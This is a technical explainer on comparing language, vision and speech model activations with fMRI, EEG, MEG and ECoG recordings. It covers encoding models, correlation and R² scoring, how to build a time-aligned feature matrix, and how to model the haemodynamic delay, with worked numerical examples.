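# Comparing AI models with human brain recordings: methods, results and what they show

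## Brain recordings, model activations and what it means to compare them

When a person listens to a story in a brain scanner, the scanner records how their brain activity changes from second to second. A language model that processes the same story produces thousands of numbers for every word. Since the late 2000s, neuroscientists and computer scientists have compared models with brain recordings by testing how well a model's numbers predict the recorded activity. They have used speech, text, photographs and film, and models ranging from simple word counts to large language models. Researchers often call a good match "alignment", by which they mean a measured statistical correspondence between model and brain, not whether an AI system shares human values.

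Researchers compare models with brain recordings to learn whether two very different systems represent the same input in similar ways. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 recent studies, ask whether brains and language models "converge toward the same internal representations of the world". If they do, researchers could study a neural network in place of a part of the brain that they cannot open up and inspect, because they can read and alter every value inside the network. Oota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a survey of the field, list more modest aims, including finding out which features of a stimulus drive a brain region, simulating neuroscience experiments, and using brain data to improve the models. Researchers disagree about how strongly a good match supports the claim that brains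 and models represent input in similar ways.

### How researchers record the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the most common source of data. It measures neural activity indirectly, through blood. Active tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in oxygen level, known as the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and takes a full three-dimensional picture, or volume, usually every 1 to 2 seconds. The interval between volumes is called the repetition time (TR). Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, used a TR of 2.0045 seconds and voxels of 2.24 by 2.24 by 4.1 millimetres. A scanner with a 3-tesla magnet, the common research strength, yields about 100,000 voxels per data set, according to Dupré la Tour,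 Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the method.

fMRI has poor time resolution. The blood response peaks about 5 seconds after the neural activity that caused it and takes even longer to fade. People speak at two or three words a second, so a 2-second volume spans about five words and also includes overlapping responses to earlier words. Analysts usually account for this by including several delayed copies of each feature in the regression.

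Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) track neural activity at the scale of milliseconds, but they locate it less precisely than fMRI does. EEG electrodes on the scalp measure voltage, while MEG sensors around the head measure the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents create. An abstract on World Wide's *encoding models* page, a listing of neuroscience talks, gives the sampling rate of MEG as about 5,000 measurements a second, compared with one every 2 seconds for fMRI. Each EEG or MEG sensor picks up a mixture of signals from many places at once, so identifying their sources is uncertain.

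Electrocorticography (ECoG) is precise in both time and space, but it requires surgery. Surgeons lay electrodes directly on the surface of the brain, usually in people with severe epilepsy, to find where the seizures start. Some of these patients agree to listen to stories while the electrodes are in place. Each electrode records from a few millimetres of tissue with millisecond timing. However, there are few patients, and surgeons place the electrodes where they are medically needed, so coverage is patchy and differs between patients.

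### What a model supplies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the output of the layer below. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many brain studies, has 12 layers with 768 activations per token in each, so a single token produces more than 9,000 activations. A vision model processes an image through layers in the same way. Its first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and its last layers respond to something closer to whole objects.

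An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A static embedding, such as one from the programs Word2Vec or GloVe, is the same wherever the word appears, so "bank" has the same vector in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". A contextual embedding also depends on the surrounding text. The activations of a GPT-2 layer at the word "bank" depend on all the text before it, so they differ between the two phrases. LITCoder, a toolkit for comparing models with brain data, has one tutorial for static embeddings and another for contextual embeddings from the layers of models like GPT-2.

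### Why a regression stands between the two

No unit in GPT-2 corresponds to a given voxel. A layer has 768 activations, while a brain scan has some 100,000 voxels, each pooling the activity of a very large number of neurons. A unit's position in the network is also arbitrary. If engineers train the same network again from a different random start, similar information may well spread differently across the units, so that unit 17 no longer has the same function.

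So researchers ask for less. They test whether some weighted sum of the model's activations reproduces the signal in a voxel:

ŷ(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₚxₚ(t)

Here x₁(t) to xₚ(t) are the activations, or other features of the stimulus, at time t, and ŷ(t) is the predicted response. A regression on part of the recording estimates the weights w separately for each voxel. This kind of regression is called an encoding model, and 22 of the 25 studies reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues used one.

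Researchers restrict the function to weighted sums because a flexible enough function could learn to recognise faces from raw pixels and so predict a face-selective voxel. The successful prediction would then be due to the function rather than its input. A weighted sum can only select and combine what the model's activations already contain in a fairly explicit form.

Even a weighted sum can usually match a signal exactly, including pure noise, if it has more weights than time points and nothing constrains the weights. Huth and colleagues, for example, had 4,104 weights per voxel and 3,737 time points to estimate them from. Analysts therefore penalise large weights and score the encoding model on held-out data, recordings not used in the fitting. Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude that if the model predicts held-out data from a part of the brain better than chance, some of the information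 in the features is also present there. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the brain and the model compute the same thing.

### Two ways to score a prediction

Most studies report the Pearson correlation, r, between the recorded response y and the predicted response ŷ. With ȳ as the mean of the recorded values and m as the mean of the predicted ones:

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(ŷ − m) / √( Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(ŷ − m)² )

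The sums run over all held-out time points. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Researchers often call the correlation on held-out data the "brain score". Recordings contain noise that no model could predict, so some studies divide the score by an estimate of the highest value any model could reach.

The other common measure is the coefficient of determination, R²:

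R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The fraction on the right divides the prediction's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the mean. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the mean.

Errors in scale or offset lower R² but leave the correlation, r, unchanged. Yin (2016), in *R-Squared, r, and Simple Linear Regression*, gives the example of the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, which correlate perfectly although every value is off by one. If the first series is the recording and the second is the prediction, R² is 0.5. If every predicted value is raised by one more, R² falls to −1, while r stays at 1.

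Textbooks often treat R² as the square of r, which explains its name. Gundersen (2021), in *Coefficient of Determination*, shows that the usual derivation rests on assumptions that hold for ordinary least squares with an intercept but not in general, and they usually fail on held-out data. When Yin checked predictions made from neural recordings, R² was negative and bore no relation to r. On any data, however, R² cannot exceed r², because r² is the value R² would take if the predictions were optimally rescaled and shifted. A correlation of 0.3, which is respectable for a single voxel, therefore means that the predictions explain at most 9% of the variance.

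Correlation suits fMRI fairly well, since the BOLD signal has no natural unit and analysts standardise it anyway. But r can be high even when an encoding model gets the size of the responses quite wrong.

### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus or from an AI model's activations. A decoding model does the reverse, inferring from brain activity what the person saw, heard or read. Decoding produces more striking demonstrations. *Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI* describes how decoding progressed from distinguishing the categories of object a person was viewing, to identifying the exact photograph from a large set, to reconstructing images with the help of deep networks.

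The review *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* identifies an advantage of encoding models for understanding a brain region. An encoding model can in principle describe everything the region does, whereas a decoding model gives only a partial description. A decoder may succeed by relying on a few informative voxels and leave the rest unexplained. An encoding model is also easy to turn into a decoder, by predicting the response to every candidate stimulus and choosing the candidate whose prediction is closest to the actual recording. Turning a decoder into an encoding model is much harder.

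### How the method began

*Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2008) used text statistics to predict fMRI activity. Nine people in a scanner viewed each of 60 concrete nouns six times, together with a picture. For every noun, the researchers calculated how often it occurred near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "hear", in a trillion-word collection of text. "Celery", for example, scored 0.84 on "eat". They modelled the activity of each voxel as a weighted sum of a noun's 25 scores.

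Mitchell and colleagues trained their models on 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the remaining two, and checked whether they could tell which image belonged to which noun. Guessing would succeed half the time. The models succeeded in 77% of cases on average, and in 62% when the two nouns came from the same category, as with "celery" and "corn". The researchers also tried replacing the verbs with 115 sets of 25 randomly drawn words. These sets averaged 60%, and none scored above 68%. The chosen verbs clearly did better, but the random words still tended to beat chance, so a model can score above chance without carefully chosen features. The pictures may also have affected the results, because some of the best-predicted voxels lay in visual areas, where the look of a stick of celery may matter as much as the meaning of the word. Mitchell and colleagues also called their assumption of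 a weighted sum debatable.

Vision researchers came to use the activations of a neural network as the features. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from electrodes in two macaque monkeys, so their result applies to human brains only by analogy. They recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and 128 in V4, which supplies most of IT's input. The monkeys saw nearly 6,000 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds. For each site, the researchers built a weighted sum of a network's outputs, which they called a "synthetic neuron", and tested it on new images.

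Across thousands of candidate networks, those that categorised objects more accurately also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.78 among the networks tuned for accuracy. The group then built a stronger four-layer network without using any neural data. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the part of the response that repeats when the animal sees the same image again), nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below the top predicted V4 best, at 51.7%. Category labels alone could not explain the result, since a hypothetical observer that knew every label perfectly predicted IT less well than the network did. Later work, which *STSBench* summarises, extended the pattern by showing that early layers predict early visual areas and later layers predict higher ones.

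Huth and colleagues applied the approach to continuous speech. Seven people, including two of the researchers, listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The researchers represented each word as a static vector of 985 numbers. Each number reflected how often the word appeared within 15 words of one of 985 common English words in a large body of text. The vectors for "month" and "week" were similar (correlation 0.74), while those for "month" and "tall" were not (−0.22). The regression also included the rate of words and the speech sounds, so that the effects of these simpler properties would not be mistaken for effects of meaning.

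The researchers tested the model on a ten-minute story they had not used to fit it. The vectors predicted activity across wide stretches of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex in both hemispheres, and the maps of which regions responded to which kinds of word were very similar across participants. Since all seven participants had grown up in Western industrial societies, Huth and colleagues left open whether the similarity came from anatomy or from shared experience.

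Because the vectors were static, the regression received the same input for a word in the middle of a story as for that word in a list. Oota and colleagues report that from 2018 on, researchers began replacing these vectors with contextual embeddings. These came first from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, and then from transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-2.

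## Turning a model's activations into a time-aligned feature matrix

"Where There's Smoke", a ten-minute story that several research groups use as test material, contains 2,308 words, according to *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023). A scanner with a TR of 2 seconds records about 300 volumes while the story plays. Each layer of GPT-2 turns the transcript into a table with 2,308 rows, one per word, and 768 columns. The regression needs a table with one row per volume, called the feature matrix. To build it, researchers time-stamp the words, run the text through the model, join pieces of words, pick a layer and resample the result to match the timing of the volumes, though published studies make different choices at every step.

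### Time-stamping the words

A forced aligner is a program that uses a recording and its transcript to work out when each word begins and ends. LeBel and colleagues transcribed their stories by hand, marked coughs, laughs and lip smacks to help the aligner, and then checked the timing of every word themselves. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) relied on the aligner alone to time 27 stories, and it missed 789 of 42,989 words, or 1.8%. Failures were much more common in messy speech. The aligner missed 6.4% of the words in "Sherlock", in which someone lying in a scanner recalls a television episode, compared with 0.3% in a professionally recorded story. Where no transcript exists, speech recognition can supply both the words and their times, as in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive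 brain recordings*.

Aligners count time from the start of the audio file, but the scanner usually starts earlier. For the "Merlin" recording in the Narratives collection, the audio file began 4.5 seconds into the scan and opened with 29 seconds of music and silence, so the story started at 33.5 seconds. In *A synchronized multimodal neuroimaging dataset for studying brain language processing*, the scan ran for 10.65 seconds before the audio, so the researchers added that amount to every time stamp.

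This correction is separate from any allowance for the delay in the blood response. The times published in *Word-timestamped transcripts of two spoken narrative recall functional neuroimaging datasets* match the scanner's clock but don't include that delay, so anyone who uses them has to allow for it exactly once, in a later step.

### Choosing how much text the model gets

GPT-2 and most current language models are causal, so later text never affects the activations at a word. Analysts choose how much earlier text to supply. *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (Jin and Wehbe, 2025) gave GPT-2 only 20 tokens. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) let the context grow to 512 tokens, cut it back to the latest 256, and let it grow again, so every token after the opening of a story had between about 256 and 512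 tokens of context.

The alternative is a fixed-length window that slides forward word by word. It gives every word the same amount of context, but the model has to reprocess the whole window for each word, which is slow for large models. The LITcoder toolkit (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) offers both methods and a third that empties the context whenever it is full. The third method takes little compute but leaves some words in the middle of a story with almost no context.

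Model activations generally match brain recordings better when the model is given more context. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) varied the context of one Llama model from 1 to 1,000 words and found that its match with MEG recordings improved as the context grew.

Liu and Kobayashi (2026), in *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs*, ran the words of each 2-second TR through the model without any preceding text. They found that static embeddings were competitive with contextual ones and sometimes better. But the contextual embeddings had at most 2 seconds of context to draw on, so this result is weak evidence about contextual embeddings in general.

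### Joining tokens and choosing a layer

When a model splits a word into several tokens, analysts usually keep the vector of the last one, because a causal model has not processed the whole word before then. Others average the word's token vectors. Liu and Kobayashi averaged all the tokens in a TR together, so a word split into three tokens counted three times as much as a word left whole.

Each layer gives a different feature matrix. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) used layer 15 of the 32 in LLaMA2-7B because middle layers had predicted brain activity well in earlier studies. Antonello and colleagues fitted a separate encoding model for every layer. Raugel and colleagues used nine layers, spaced evenly from 10% to 90% of the way through each model. They reduced each layer's matrix to 50 columns, which made models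 of different widths easier to compare. To do this, they used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with a few weighted combinations that keep most of the variation.

### Vectors and single numbers

The 768 columns of a GPT-2 layer are useful only together, since nobody can say in advance what any one of them stands for. Language models also supply measures that fill a single column and have a definite meaning. The most common is surprisal:

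surprisal(w) = −log P(w | preceding text)

With logarithms to base 2, a word to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction was before the word came:

entropy = −Σ P(v | preceding text) × log P(v | preceding text)

Entropy is a sum over every possible next word, so it can be low even when the word that comes has high surprisal. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the unlikely word has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Entropy is fixed before the word begins, so the analyst has to decide whether to enter it at that word or at the end of the previous one.

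Researchers can interpret the sign of a regression weight on surprisal, but not the sign of a weight on column 412 of a GPT-2 layer. In *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of column on fMRI data from Cantonese-speaking children. They used embeddings to measure how well the story's context predicted the response, and ran a separate regression on surprisal, entropy and "semantic update", a measure of how much the model's representation changes as new text arrives. In a range of regions, the weights were negative for surprisal and positive for entropy. Each weight describes one feature with the others held constant, so it could change if the researchers added or removed a column. The signs also may not hold for other material, because the 23 children heard only one story, just over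 four minutes long.

Models can rank in opposite orders depending on which of the two kinds of column is used. Antonello and colleagues found that vectors from larger models generally predicted fMRI responses better. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models and found that surprisal from larger models predicted the responses worse.

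Joining tokens is simpler for surprisal than for vectors. A word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. But many tokenisers attach the space between two words to the start of the second word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities can then sum to more than 1. If a model is certain that the next token is "car", with its leading space, and that "pet" follows, multiplying token probabilities gives both "car" and "carpet" a probability of 1. The calculation for "car" omits the probability that the word ends there. The paper corrects for this by moving the probability of each space to the word before it.

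### Resampling to the scanner's clock

There are four common ways to turn the words within one TR into one row. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of the final token in the TR. Mean pooling averages the word vectors, and sum pooling adds them. Lanczos interpolation also adds them, but weights each one by its word's distance in time from the volume.

LeBel and colleagues describe the Lanczos method in three steps. They place a spike at the midpoint of each word, as high as the word's feature value. They smooth the row of spikes with a filter that removes fluctuations faster than 0.25 Hz, the fastest that one measurement every 2 seconds can capture. Then they read off the smoothed curve at the time of each volume. With the usual three-lobed filter, a word that lies x TRs from a volume gets the weight

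L(x) = [sin(πx) / (πx)] × [sin(πx/3) / (πx/3)], for x between −3 and 3, and 0 beyond

The weight is 1 at the volume itself, 0.61 halfway to the next volume and 0 a full TR away. Beyond that it oscillates around zero, never by more than 0.15. Lanczos counts a word on the border between two TRs equally towards both rows, whereas with the other three methods a word that starts a millisecond later can land in a different row.

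Binhuraib and colleagues compared all four methods on three story-listening data sets, using the smallest GPT-2 model. Mean and sum pooling scored about the same, Lanczos matched or slightly beat them, and last-token pooling consistently scored lowest. The last token's vector depends on the earlier words in the TR, but it evidently loses some of the information about them that helps predict the response. The choice of pooling method can also change which model scores higher.

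### A worked example

Suppose the feature is surprisal in bits, the TR is 2 seconds, and nine words fall into four TRs as follows.

| TR | Surprisal of each word | Number of words | Last | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 3.0, 0.5, 0.5, 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | none | 0 | empty | 0 | empty |
| 4 | 1.0, 4.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 5 | 2.5 |

TR 2 is the most surprising if we sum over its words, but TR 4 is the most surprising if we use the mean or the last word. Both are correct because TR 2 carried more information in total and TR 4 carried more per word.

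Summed surprisal correlates at 0.91 with the number of words. A voxel that responds only to how fast someone is talking would therefore appear to respond to surprisal. Lanczos interpolation has the same weakness because it also adds up the words' values. LeBel and colleagues note that the method assumes the brain's total response is the sum of its responses to individual words. If that is true, summing is the right choice, but the feature matrix also needs a column for word rate.

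*Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) dealt with this by regressing word rate out of surprisal and using the remainder. The remainder still predicted activity in the language network, and did so better than in the auditory network. Kolling and Toneva scored words on 65 properties of meaning, such as "motion" and "face", and summed the scores within each TR. Word rate made all 65 of the resulting columns more alike. The pattern of correlations among the summed columns matched the pattern among single words at 0.81, and at 0.95 after they removed the effect of the number of content words.

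When items arrive at a fixed rate, the problem disappears because the sum and the mean differ only in scale. In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), participants read one word every half second during scans with a 2-second TR. Each full TR held four words, so the sum was always four times the mean. The same reasoning explains why *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) summed word features but averaged sound features. Every TR held 150 sound frames, so the sum would always have been 150 times the mean.

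### EEG, MEG and ECoG

Recordings with millisecond timing have the opposite problem, with many measurements for every word. One solution is to keep one row per word and take a window of the recording around each word. In *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used windows from 2 seconds before to 2 seconds after the start of each of about 5,000 words, and fitted a separate regression for each lag. No pooling is necessary, because word 300 in the transcript is row 300 in the matrix.

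The other solution is to sample at regular intervals and fill in the gaps between words. Jin and Wehbe sampled their features 50 times a second and repeated each word's GPT-2 vector for as long as the word lasted. They added 44 columns for speech sounds and 40 for the sound spectrum to the vector's 768. Repeating the vector means that a word's first row already identifies the whole word, when the listener has heard only its opening sound. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, avoided this by adding each word's features only after the word had ended. They sampled four times a second, and each row summed the features of all words that had finished in the previous half second.

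### Images, film and sound

Photographs need no resampling, because the analyst reduces the recording to one response per image and runs each image through the vision model once. The nearly 6,000 pictures that Yamins and colleagues showed to monkeys therefore give nearly 6,000 rows. A layer of a vision model often produces values for a grid of positions in the image. The analyst either keeps the values from every position as separate columns, which can mean hundreds of thousands of columns, or averages over positions and loses information about where things are.

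When the stimulus is a film, its features have to be aligned in time with the brain recording. Oota and colleagues describe a data set of short clips shown at 15 frames a second, so each 2-second TR covers 30 frames. Analysts can run an image model on every frame and average the 30 results, but averaging discards the order of the frames, so a clip played in reverse gives the same row. A video model can represent motion because it takes several frames at once. Its window should end at the time stamp, because a window centred there includes frames that the viewer has not yet seen.

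Speech models work directly on the sound and need no transcript. Many of them, such as HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, are bidirectional, so their activations at any moment depend on later sound as well as earlier sound. Antonello and colleagues therefore cut the audio into 16-second windows, one every 100 milliseconds, ran each through the model separately and kept only the activations at the end of the window, which later sound cannot affect. They then used Lanczos interpolation to resample the results to the scanner's sampling times. Shimizu and colleagues spaced their windows 250 milliseconds apart to match their 4 Hz recordings, so they didn't need to resample. They also tried window lengths from half a second to 30 seconds. The best length was 30 seconds for HuBERT and Whisper but 5 seconds for a third model, WavLM, so using one length for all three would have disadvantaged at least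 one of them.

### Models that act or reason in steps

A model that plays a game or writes out its reasoning produces activations step by step, and a step has no natural length in seconds. A reasoning model might generate 500 tokens on a puzzle that a person solves in eight seconds. Spreading the tokens evenly over the eight seconds would produce a matrix of the right size, but nothing would justify pairing token 250 with the fourth second.

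To align a model's activations with a brain recording, the researcher needs events that the person also experienced. Researchers have compared reasoning models with human brain activity during games, where the frames on the screen can serve as these events. The researcher can feed the model the frames the player saw, along with the player's moves, and give the activations at each frame that frame's time stamp. If the model plays its own game instead, it soon faces different situations from the player, and the rows of the feature matrix no longer match what the player experienced.

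When a person and a model solve the same puzzle, the only events they share may be the appearance of the question and the answer. It is then safer to use one row per puzzle, taken from the model's last step or averaged over all its steps, and compare it with the person's overall brain response to that puzzle. This comparison can't show the order of processing within a puzzle, and it needs many puzzles to provide enough rows.

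### Common errors and how to find them

Time stamps can be wrong by a constant amount, or they can drift, which happens when the analyst rounds the TR. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), the TR was 2.0045 seconds. Rounding this to 2 seconds adds an error of 4.5 milliseconds per volume, which grows to about 2 seconds, or one row of the matrix, after 15 minutes.

Sound is a good test of alignment because activity in auditory cortex follows it closely. Zada and colleagues correlated the loudness of their podcast with each electrode's signal at a range of lags, and confirmed that the brain's response came just after the sound. They also averaged the signal around the start of every word and found a sharp rise there, which confirmed the transcript's timing. Running the loudness test separately on the beginning and end of a recording would reveal drift, because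 the lag with the strongest correlation would change.

Nastase and colleagues instead compared activity in each listener's auditory cortex with the average of the other listeners. They recommended excluding a scan if the correlation was below 0.10 or peaked more than 3 TRs away from zero lag, which ruled out 27 of 891 scans. This test detects scans in which the story started at the wrong moment or the listener was not following it. It cannot detect a mistake in the transcript, because all listeners to a story share the same transcript.

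Features can score well even if they include context the listener had not yet heard. Raugel and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two bidirectional language models whose vector for a word also reflects the words after it. Their overall match with the MEG recordings was comparable to that of the causal models, and only the order in which their layers matched the brain over time was clearly worse. A direct check is to cut the transcript off after a word, run the model again and confirm that the word's vector is unchanged apart from rounding. Lanczos interpolation also adds a little information from later words, because its weights extend three TRs in both directions. That matters little for the slow fMRI signal, but it would spoil a study of whether the brain anticipates words.

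Empty TRs cause the most trouble when software fills them without warning. If the empty mean in the worked example becomes 0, the column correlates at 0.57 with the number of words, although the feature was supposed to be free of word rate. If the gap is filled with the average of the other three rows instead, the correlation is −0.38. *Neuroscout, a unified platform for generalizable and reproducible fMRI research* uses the average for words missing from its frequency dictionary, by centring the column on zero and then entering 0. Liu and Kobayashi filled silent TRs with the embedding of a special token in their static features and with zeros in their contextual ones, so the two sets they compared also differed in how they marked silence. Counting the words in each TR and correlating every column with the counts will expose such problems. The counts also show TRs that are empty only because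 the aligner failed to locate the words.

Rows can also become misaligned with the transcript when a tokeniser splits words or a script drops punctuation. To prevent this, Zada and colleagues store a separate copy of the transcript with each set of features, with one line per row of the matrix. LeBel and colleagues remove the first and last ten volumes of each scan, and unless the analyst removes the matching rows from the features, every word will be 20 seconds away from the response it caused.

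## Allowing for the delay between a stimulus and the brain's response

Row 50 of a finished feature matrix describes the words spoken during volume 50. The fMRI signal in volume 50 mostly reflects words from two or three volumes earlier, because the blood response is slow. EEG, MEG and ECoG don't have this delay, but the brain's response to a word still unfolds over several hundred milliseconds.

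Ignoring the delay makes a model's predictions of brain responses less accurate. *Visualize the hemodynamic response*, a notebook from the Gallant Lab tutorial series by Dupré la Tour and colleagues, uses two hours of fMRI from a person watching short film clips. Its features are labels for the objects and actions on screen. In the voxels that these features could predict at all, a regression with delayed features scored far higher than one without delays.

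Analysts allow for the delay by shifting one signal against the other and correlating them, convolving the features with a standard response curve, estimating the response curve as part of the regression, or fitting a separate regression at each lag.

### Correlating two signals at a range of lags

The simplest method takes one model signal x, such as surprisal, and one brain signal y, and computes their correlation at every lag k:

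c(k) = corr( x(t − k), y(t) )

The lag with the highest correlation is an estimate of the delay. This method needs no fitting, so it suits quick checks such as the loudness test for a misaligned transcript. It handles one column at a time, so it can't combine the hundreds of activations in a layer.

Correlating a brain signal with a feature at each lag separately blurs the response when the feature changes slowly. Suppose the signal responds exactly two steps after the stimulus, and the feature correlates with itself at 0.5 one step away, 0.25 two steps away and 0.125 three steps away. The correlation between signal and feature at lags from −1 to 4, as a fraction of its peak, is then 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so a response at a single lag looks like a broad one that begins before the stimulus.

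Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, demonstrated this with EEG. When a person listened to noise whose loudness varied at random, so its level at one moment did not predict its level later, lagged correlation and regression produced almost identical responses. With an audiobook, lagged correlation smeared the response in time. For natural speech, it therefore gives a rough idea of the delay but not of the response's shape.

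### Convolving the features with a standard response

The second method assumes that the blood response has the same known shape everywhere. AFNI's *FMRI Task-Based Data*, a handout for users of a common fMRI analysis program, gives one such shape, a gamma curve:

h(t) = tᵖ × exp(−t/q), for t > 0

The curve rises, peaks at t = p × q and falls away more slowly, so p = 10 and q = 0.5 seconds put the peak at 5 seconds. The "canonical" response in many studies subtracts a second, later gamma curve to reproduce the dip below baseline that follows the peak. The analyst convolves each feature with the curve:

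x̃(t) = Σₖ h(k) × x(t − k)

Each value of the feature contributes a copy of the curve, scaled by that value, and the overlapping copies add up. *The Hemodynamic Response Function (HRF)*, from Andy's Brain Book, explains that if we know the response to a very brief stimulus, we can use this sum to predict the response to stimuli of any length, in any combination.

Convolution adds no columns, so 1,600 activations remain 1,600 columns, which helps when recordings are short. It also gives a feature like surprisal a single weight, which is easier to interpret than a separate weight for every delay.

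The weakness of using a standard response is that it assumes one shape, while haemodynamic responses vary between people and between brain regions (Handwerker, Ollinger and D'Esposito, 2004, *Variation of BOLD hemodynamic responses across subjects and brain regions*). A model will get a lower brain score in a region that responds more slowly or quickly than the standard, even if the model's features describe the region's activity perfectly.

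### Letting the regression learn the response

A finite impulse response (FIR) model includes several delayed copies of every feature and learns a weight for each:

ŷ(t) = Σ_d Σₖ w(d, k) × x(d, t − k)

Here x(d, t − k) is feature d's value k volumes earlier, and w(d, k) is the weight for that feature at that delay. The regression runs separately for each voxel, so the learned response can differ between voxels and between features.

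In the surprisal example, the sums for the four TRs were 4, 6, 0 and 5. With delays of one and two TRs, the input rows for the regression are (0, 0), (4, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). The last column of the table shows the alternative, convolution with a fixed response that reaches half strength after one TR and full strength after two.

| TR | Summed surprisal | Delayed by one TR | Delayed by two TRs | Convolved with a fixed response |
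|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The 5 from TR 4 never reaches the delayed columns, because its response falls in TRs 5 and 6. The scanner therefore has to keep running for a few volumes after a story ends to capture the response to the last words. The zeros at the top are correct only if silence preceded the story. If an analyst joins several recordings, each story's values have to be delayed separately, or the end of one story will appear to cause the response to the start of the next.

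The convolved column is 0.5 times the first delayed column plus 1 times the second, so convolution is an FIR model with weights fixed in advance. If a voxel's entire response comes after one TR, its signal is 0, 4, 6, 0. The convolved column's correlation with that signal is only 0.42, even though the voxel responds only to surprisal and the recording has no noise. An FIR model with weights estimated from the data fits the signal exactly, with weights of 1 and 0.

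Gallant Lab refitted the film model with delays of 0 to 6 TRs for the ten best-predicted of some 84,000 voxels. In each voxel, the weights for the feature with the largest weights rose and fell across the delays like a haemodynamic response, although nothing in the regression required that shape. A typical voxel's weights would be noisier.

FIR models are now the usual choice for fMRI. López-Cardona and colleagues list 13 of their 25 studies as using one, and Binhuraib and colleagues made modelling haemodynamic delay a standard step in LITcoder.

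The disadvantage is that each delay adds a column for every feature. A layer of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,600 activations, so four delays make 6,400 columns. A ten-minute run with a 2-second TR has only 300 rows. With 21 times as many weights as time points, the regression needs a penalty on large weights. Longer recordings can still have fewer rows than columns. Gallant Lab had more rows than columns before adding delays, with 3,600 training volumes and 1,705 features, but four delays raised the number of columns to 6,820.

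Some of this flexibility is probably wasted, because the FIR model allows 1,600 different response shapes in one voxel even though the same blood vessels produce all of them. AFNI describes a compromise that uses one main shape with a little room for adjustment. If the adjustment takes one extra column per feature, for example one that moves the peak slightly earlier or later, the 1,600 activations need 3,200 columns instead of 6,400.

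### The same model in milliseconds

Researchers who work with EEG and MEG call the learned weights a temporal response function (TRF). Crosse and colleagues write the model as

r(t, n) = Σ_τ w(τ, n) × s(t − τ) + ε(t, n)

where r is the signal at sensor n, s is a feature of the stimulus, τ is the lag and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. This is the FIR model with one feature, with a sensor in place of a voxel and milliseconds in place of TRs. Further features simply add a second sum.

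The finer time scale multiplies the number of columns. At 128 samples a second, covering lags from −100 to 400 ms takes about 65 columns per feature, so 1,600 activations would need 104,000. TRFs are therefore most practical with a few features, such as loudness, word onsets and surprisal, or with activations first reduced to a few components.

Without a penalty, the weights have an exact solution, which also shows how regression avoids the blurring that affects lagged correlation:

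w = (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀr

The matrix S contains the delayed copies of the feature, one per column. Sᵀr is the feature's covariance with the brain signal at each lag, which is the lagged correlation apart from scaling. SᵀS describes how the feature correlates with itself across lags, and multiplying Sᵀr by the inverse of SᵀS removes the blur this self-correlation causes.

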